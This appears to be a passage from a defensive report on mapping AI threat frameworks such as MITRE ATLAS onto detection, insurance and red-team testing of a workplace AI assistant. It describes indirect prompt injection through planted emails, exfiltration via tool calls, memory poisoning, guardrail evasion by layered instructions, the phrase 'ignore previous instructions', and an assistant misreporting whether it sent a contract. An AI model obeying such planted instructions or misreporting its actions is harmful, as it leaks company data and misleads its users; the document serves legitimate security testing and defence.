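A good detection rule can also stop working. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports on 14,652 detections that the security company Conifers assessed for its customers. In the average organisation, 47 percent needed attention. Dashboards still showed all of these as deployed, though some contained conditions that could never be true and others searched the wrong table or relied on data that no longer arrived.

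Conifers sells a remedy, so its figure for "needs attention" may be too high. Conifers puts average protection at 64 percent of ATT&CK techniques, while UltraViolet cites industry research that puts it at 21 percent. Conifers counts only the techniques relevant to each customer, which probably explains part of the gap.

### When the log holds only text

All this evidence comes from conventional systems, whose logs record events, such as a program starting or a file changing, in fixed fields. A chatbot's log may contain only questions and answers. In the Copilot attack, such a log would show an employee asking for a supplier's bank details and getting a plausible account number, and no rule applied to that log could detect that the number was false.

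The idea of implementations also applies here if the team defines them by route, since the possible wordings are endless. For the workplace assistant, the routes might be an email, a shared document, a web page, a tool description and a saved note. If the company can trace instructions that arrive by email or shared document but not by the other three routes, its coverage of indirect prompt injection is 2/5.

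Here too, a detection rule is more robust if it looks for something the attacker needs to happen, such as a message that sends a contract to a new recipient, than if it searches the prompt for words the attacker chooses, such as "ignore previous instructions". To write the more robust rule, the company must log every tool call with its inputs, every approval, every change to memory and the source of each passage the model read.

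Precision will be the hardest of the three. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique ambiguous if defenders can't tell from the data it leaves behind whether the intent was malicious. Sending an email through an assistant is an example. For conventional systems, the Center recommends adding context, such as what happened before and after the event, and finding the smallest set of logs that supplies it.

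Context can make alerts much more accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 messages a month, five of which are thefts. A rule catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, so analysts get about 104 alerts, of which only 4 percent are real. If the rule also requires that the assistant had just read text from outside the company, it might still catch four thefts but flag only 0.1 percent of legitimate messages. Analysts would then get about 14 alerts, 29 percent of them real, and a small team could read them all.

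The stricter rule would miss delayed instructions, however, unless the log also records where saved notes came from.

### Describing and sharing incidents

After an attack, the team can use the same labels to tell others what happened. MITRE runs an incident-sharing database for ATLAS and, in its OpenClaw report, asks readers to send in incidents and new case studies. Another company can then recognise the steps and check its own system before the same attacker targets it.

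ATT&CK labels alone are a poor way to share information about threats. Virkud and colleagues looked at 37 malicious programs, vulnerabilities and groups for which at least two products had specific rules. The vendors often labelled the same threat with different ATT&CK techniques, and the researchers judged the differing labels equally valid. Analysts using different products could therefore reach different conclusions about the same threat.

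Technique names also change. The technique called Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application in MITRE's OpenClaw report appears in the July data as Prompt Infiltration. A useful report gives each technique's number and the ATLAS version, and describes each step in a sentence or two so that the recipient can check the label.

### Insurers and the threat catalogues

Insurers have started to need the same vocabulary as security teams. If the workplace assistant gives an employee a false account number and she sends money to it, the loss might count as a cyber incident, a crime or a professional error, and the company may have a different insurance policy for each. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps 55 threats, drawn largely from OWASP's lists and ATLAS, to 26 insurance products and exclusions.

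Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative (the product expressly covers the threat), silent (it neither covers nor excludes it), excluded, or without a public position. A dispute over prompt injection under an ordinary cyber policy could depend on whether the attack counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". A thief who emails a mailbox that accepts all email has arguably not had unauthorised access.

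Leung and colleagues coded a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing material named it. They say this measures what insurers claim in public and is an upper bound on express cover, since the contract may be narrower. A mapped threat may therefore not be insured, just as a tagged technique may not be detected.

Leung and colleagues' most practical conclusion is that a system needs controls before it is insured if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the workplace assistant has all three parts. They think it is a harder problem that a few companies supply most models, because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of insured firms on the same day. The lists of threats to a single application don't help an insurer estimate those losses.

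### Do users of the frameworks suffer less harm?

There seems to be no published evidence that organisations using these frameworks have fewer or smaller incidents. Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS based on its consultants' experience and gives no outcome data. Cunningham and Dotter measure the success of MITRE's Secure AI project by what it added to ATLAS. The Center's detection research comes closest, but it concerns better detection rules, which are only a means of reducing harm.

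Comparing companies that use a framework with those that don't wouldn't settle whether it works. Banks are keen users of ATLAS, but they also have large security departments and attract more thieves. Companies with good detection also notice attacks that others miss, so a framework that works could raise the number of incidents its users report.

A randomised trial could deal with both problems, and an insurer would be well placed to run one. It could randomly choose half of a group of willing customers and offer them several days of help applying ATLAS to their AI systems. The other half would get the same number of days of general security advice, so that any difference came from the framework rather than the attention. After a year, investigators who didn't know which group each company was in would compare insured losses and the time each company took to contain an attack.

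If 5 percent of companies normally suffer a serious AI incident in a year and the framework halves that rate, the trial would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

They could get an earlier answer by sending every company, with its consent, the same harmless planted emails and recording whether its assistant obeyed them and whether anyone noticed. If half the assistants in one group obeyed and 35 percent in the other, about 170 companies per group would be enough to detect the difference. The emails would need to use some attacks that are in ATLAS and some that aren't, because otherwise the trial would mostly show that companies do better against attacks they have already seen.

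## How red teams use the frameworks, and what a tested cell shows

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission and reports what worked. A framework first helps the team set the scope. The company and the testers can go through the ATLAS columns and agree on what to allow. For example, a tester may send a planted email to the assistant but may not phish a real supplier. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* refers testers to a table of threats organised by asset, impact and attack surface, which suits a company that knows what it wants to protect but not how anyone would attack it.

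Testers can then take scenarios from the ATLAS case studies. The Copilot case gives a complete route from an email to a false account number, and testers can replace the bank details with whatever their own assistant handles. The team can also divide the work by technique, with one tester taking retrieval and memory and another taking tools and permissions. But a damaging attack usually uses several techniques, so someone has to be responsible for the whole route. The technique identifiers in the final report let the defending team look up mitigations and check its detection rules.

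### A short test of the workplace assistant

The testers would work on a copy of the assistant with made-up contracts, test mailboxes and no connection to anyone else's systems. Five ATLAS techniques make a reasonable start:

| Technique | What the testers do | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Plant a harmless instruction in a supplier's email | The assistant's answer contains an agreed code word |
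| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Plant an instruction to search the mailbox | The log shows a search that the employee didn't request |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Plant an instruction to send out a dummy contract | The contract arrives in a test mailbox outside the company |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Get the assistant to save a note, then delete the email and start a new conversation | The note changes a later answer |
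| LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | Ask for a restricted document from an ordinary employee's account | The answer contains a made-up secret from the document |

The numbers help readers who know a technique by another name. Cisco, for example, still lists AML.T0053 as LLM Plugin Compromise.

Each success in the table is an event that the testers can check without asking the model. An assistant may write that it has sent the contract when it hasn't, or send it and say nothing.

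The testers should also run the same tasks with ordinary emails. If the assistant sometimes attaches a contract to a reply without any planted instruction, the company has a problem that a prompt injection filter would not solve.

### MITRE's emulation work

Threat emulation is a narrower exercise in which testers reproduce the recorded behaviour of real attackers, often to see whether the defenders notice. In early 2023 MITRE released two plugins for Caldera, its threat emulation tool. The plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, added implementations of ATLAS techniques and profiles of adversaries who target AI systems.

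In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) also listed ways of emulating threats to AI among the aims for the next stage of the work. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported guidance, best practices and a structure for playbooks. The first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code consists of playbooks for Ansible, a program that sets up software from written instructions. Testers can choose which model the chatbot runs on.

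That choice is useful because a company considering a new model could run the same scenario on the old and new models and change nothing else. However, in May 2026 the code and its integration into Caldera through new plugins were only "planned for public release" on GitHub. Cunningham and Dotter say the work will continue in the 2026 phase of the project. Until MITRE publishes the code, outsiders can't tell how closely the scenario follows a recorded attack. Testing a chatbot without tools would also cover only the first row of the test plan above.

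### How PyRIT and garak organise tests

Testers can use open-source tools such as *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool), now in version 1.2.1, which Microsoft's AI Red Team develops with outside contributors. A PyRIT scenario runs a set of attack techniques against a set of objectives. Microsoft's *Attack Techniques* defines the technique as how the attack works, such as a role play, and the objective as what the tester is trying to make the system do. Separating the two lets a tester try one role play on many objectives.

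PyRIT uses "technique" differently from ATLAS. Its catalogue lists 11 techniques, including role play, gradual escalation, and attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Judging by their names, most would fall under a single ATLAS entry, LLM Jailbreak, so a team could run most of the catalogue and fill only one cell of the matrix.

The catalogue has no ATLAS or OWASP identifiers. Its tags cover practical matters, such as whether an attack takes one message or several. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Scenarios* listed ten built-in scenarios, on subjects such as jailbreaks, leakage, scams and psychosocial harm. PyRIT groups results by technique by default, and testers can attach labels to a run. A team can use these labels to record ATLAS identifiers, but has to do the mapping itself.

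Few of those scenarios resemble an attack through the assistant's mailbox. Microsoft (2025) has added agent tests to its Foundry platform. The tests cover sensitive data, prohibited actions, task adherence and prompt injection, which too are risk categories rather than ATLAS techniques. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, produced with the OWASP AI Exchange, describes how PyRIT supports tests of memory poisoning and tool misuse, but also reports gaps in automated testing of autonomous systems.

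NVIDIA's scanner garak does use framework labels. Its probes send prompts, and its detectors evaluate the answers. Each probe has tags, and testers can select probes by OWASP number or group the report by OWASP category. The documentation names one other grouping, from the AI vulnerability database AVID, and doesn't mention ATLAS. By default, garak groups results by its own modules.

The OWASP tags in garak don't include the year of the list they refer to. The documentation has an example from a 2024 version, where the tag "owasp:llm06" is on a probe that uses begging to try to get a Windows product key from a model. The tag fits OWASP's first list, where number six was Sensitive Information Disclosure. A manager who read it against the current list would conclude that the scan had tested for runaway costs.

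Labels can mislead even when the numbering is right. Another testing tool, promptfoo, has shorthands for several ATLAS tactics. Its tests for Resource Development check whether the model refuses requests about cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. In ATLAS, that tactic covers attackers who build, buy or steal what they need for an attack on an AI system. A chatbot's refusal to discuss drugs does not hinder those attackers, but the company could still mark the column as tested.

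### What two red teams recorded

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team uses its own categories alongside ATLAS. For each finding, the team records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. It maps techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS "whenever possible", which implies that some have no counterpart in either.

The actor can be benign. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a user in distress, the team counts it as a finding. The team divides impacts into security and safety. Security includes the data theft and model attacks that ATT&CK and ATLAS describe. Safety covers hate speech, self-harm and child abuse content, and the team works out these categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A test plan drawn only from ATLAS would have left out most of the safety impacts.

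NVIDIA's AI red team organizes its advice by faults in the application. One fault is running code that the model writes. In the team's example, an attacker runs his own code by wrapping a malicious instruction in layers of text that get past the guardrails and system prompts. The team recommends that the application work out what the model's answer is asking for and match it to a fixed set of permitted functions. Another fault is weak access control on the documents that a RAG system searches. An employee asking an innocent question could be shown a salary file, so a tester who only imitated adversaries might miss this fault.

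### Why ten failed attacks prove little

Suppose one of the planted emails makes the workplace assistant send out a contract 2 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability that ten in a row fail is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, so testers who stop at ten will usually report that the attack doesn't work.

If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, testers need 149 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The chance that all n attempts fail is 0.98^n, which is no more than 0.05 when n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

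They can also calculate which success rates ten failures rule out. The 95 percent upper bound is the success rate p at which ten straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent, so ten failures don't rule out an attack that works one time in four.

| Attempts, all failed | Chance of missing a 2% attack | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
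|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 30 | 55% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 149 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A 2 percent success rate matters because attackers can easily send many emails. An attacker who sends the email to 200 employees using the same assistant can expect about four successes.

By default, garak sends each prompt five times, which would miss an attack that succeeds 2 percent of the time in about 90 percent of tests. But garak's *Writing a Probe* calls for at least about 30 prompts in each contributed probe, which makes 150 attempts at the default setting. That gives about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, if every prompt has the same 2 percent chance and the attempts are independent.

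### When attempts aren't independent

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Repeating one email doesn't tell the testers much about other emails. Suppose half of all possible variants succeed 4 percent of the time and the other half never do, for an average of 2 percent. Testers who write a new variant for each of 149 attempts will miss the weakness about 5 percent of the time. If they choose one variant and send it 149 times, they will miss it about half the time, because half the variants never work.

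A note the assistant saves to memory during one attempt may also make later ones more likely to succeed, so testers should clear the memory between attempts unless they are testing memory itself.

The most serious problem is that real attackers learn. An attacker who sees a refusal can change the wording, the route or the tool. Suppose an attacker starts with a 2 percent chance of success and learns enough from each failure to add two percentage points, reaching 20 percent on the tenth try. The chance of at least one success in ten tries would be about 69 percent, compared with 18 percent for an attacker who kept repeating the first attempt.

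PyRIT can imitate some of this. In Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios*, the software tries each technique, then mostly chooses the one with the best record so far, and stops at the first success. This finds weaknesses faster, but the resulting success rate isn't the rate for any single attack, and the formulas above don't apply to it.

An overall success rate can also hide how the successes are distributed across prompts. If a scan sends each of five prompts five times and succeeds in five of the 25 attempts, its success rate is 20 percent whether one prompt worked every time or each prompt worked once. In the second case, an attacker who tries any one of the prompts five times can expect to get through.

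garak's *Reporting* describes a measure called hit@k that separates the two cases. It estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts with a prompt succeeds, then averages over the prompts. For a prompt with n answers, c of them successful, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C counts the ways of choosing k answers. With five answers and one success, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. The two scans have the same hit@1, 20 percent, but their hit@5 is 20 percent and 100 percent.

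The testers can avoid much of this uncertainty for controls outside the model by replacing the model with a short script. The script calls the mail tool as a hijacked model would, and the testers check whether the mail server refuses to send the contract. The server applies the same rule every time, so a few attempts per rule are enough. A company with little money for testing should do this first, because it shows what happens when an injection works.

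### Comparable tests and familiar attacks

The main argument for testing by framework is that it makes results comparable. According to the OECD's description of PyRIT, one goal is for researchers to measure a system against various categories of harm and use the result as a baseline for later versions. If testers invented new attacks each time, fewer successful attacks could mean that the assistant had improved or that the testers had run out of ideas. A framework also makes omissions visible, since a team may not notice that it has never tested the assistant's memory until it sees the empty cell.

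Testers may try only the attacks on the list. They could miss a great deal, as CAISI found when its best new attack far outperformed the best existing one. A company that repeated the old attack after every update would have seen consistent results while badly underestimating its risk. Developers may also unintentionally tune the assistant to pass the tests they know.

Tools reinforce the habit. The maintainers of garak accept a new probe only if research or experiments have already shown that it works. The rule is sensible because each probe adds to the time and money that all users spend, but it means the scanner always lags behind attackers who find new techniques.

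Sharing a cell does not seem enough to make two tests comparable. One team can mark AML.T0051 as tested after sending a single email in English, and another after 300 attempts in six languages. Results are comparable when the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring are the same, and teams can keep those constant without a framework.

A red team can get most of both benefits by dividing its time. It spends part of that time repeating a fixed set of tests after every change to the assistant. In the remaining time, testers work from the data flow diagram and a goal, such as getting a contract out of the company, and look up ATLAS techniques only when they write up what they did. If a finding fits no cell, the team has a reason to send MITRE a case study. The team adds successful new attacks to the fixed set to keep it current.

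### What to report besides the cell

Here is an entry for one row of the test plan, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | AML.T0086, ATLAS release 2026.07 |
| System | Versions of the assistant and its model, tool settings, date |
| Variants | 12 emails, differing in language, disguise and pretext |
| Attempts | 25 per variant, 300 in total, with memory cleared each time |
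| Successes | 6 in total (2%): three each from two variants that imitate a reply in an existing conversation |
| Consequence | A dummy contract reached an outside mailbox without an employee's approval |
| Detection | No alert |
| Not tested | Web pages, shared documents, instructions in images |

The two successful variants each worked 12 percent of the time, six times the overall rate. With only 25 attempts each, the 95 percent confidence interval for either runs from about 3 to 31 percent. The testers singled them out because they did well, so the figure may be partly luck, and new attempts would give a fairer estimate. The other ten variants can't be assumed safe either, since 25 failures each still leave an upper bound of about 11 percent on their success rates.

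The company should respond most urgently to the attacks with the worst consequences. An attack that sends out a contract 2 percent of the time deserves attention before one that adds a code word to an answer 60 percent of the time. On a matrix that shows only which techniques the team has tested, both cells would be the same colour.
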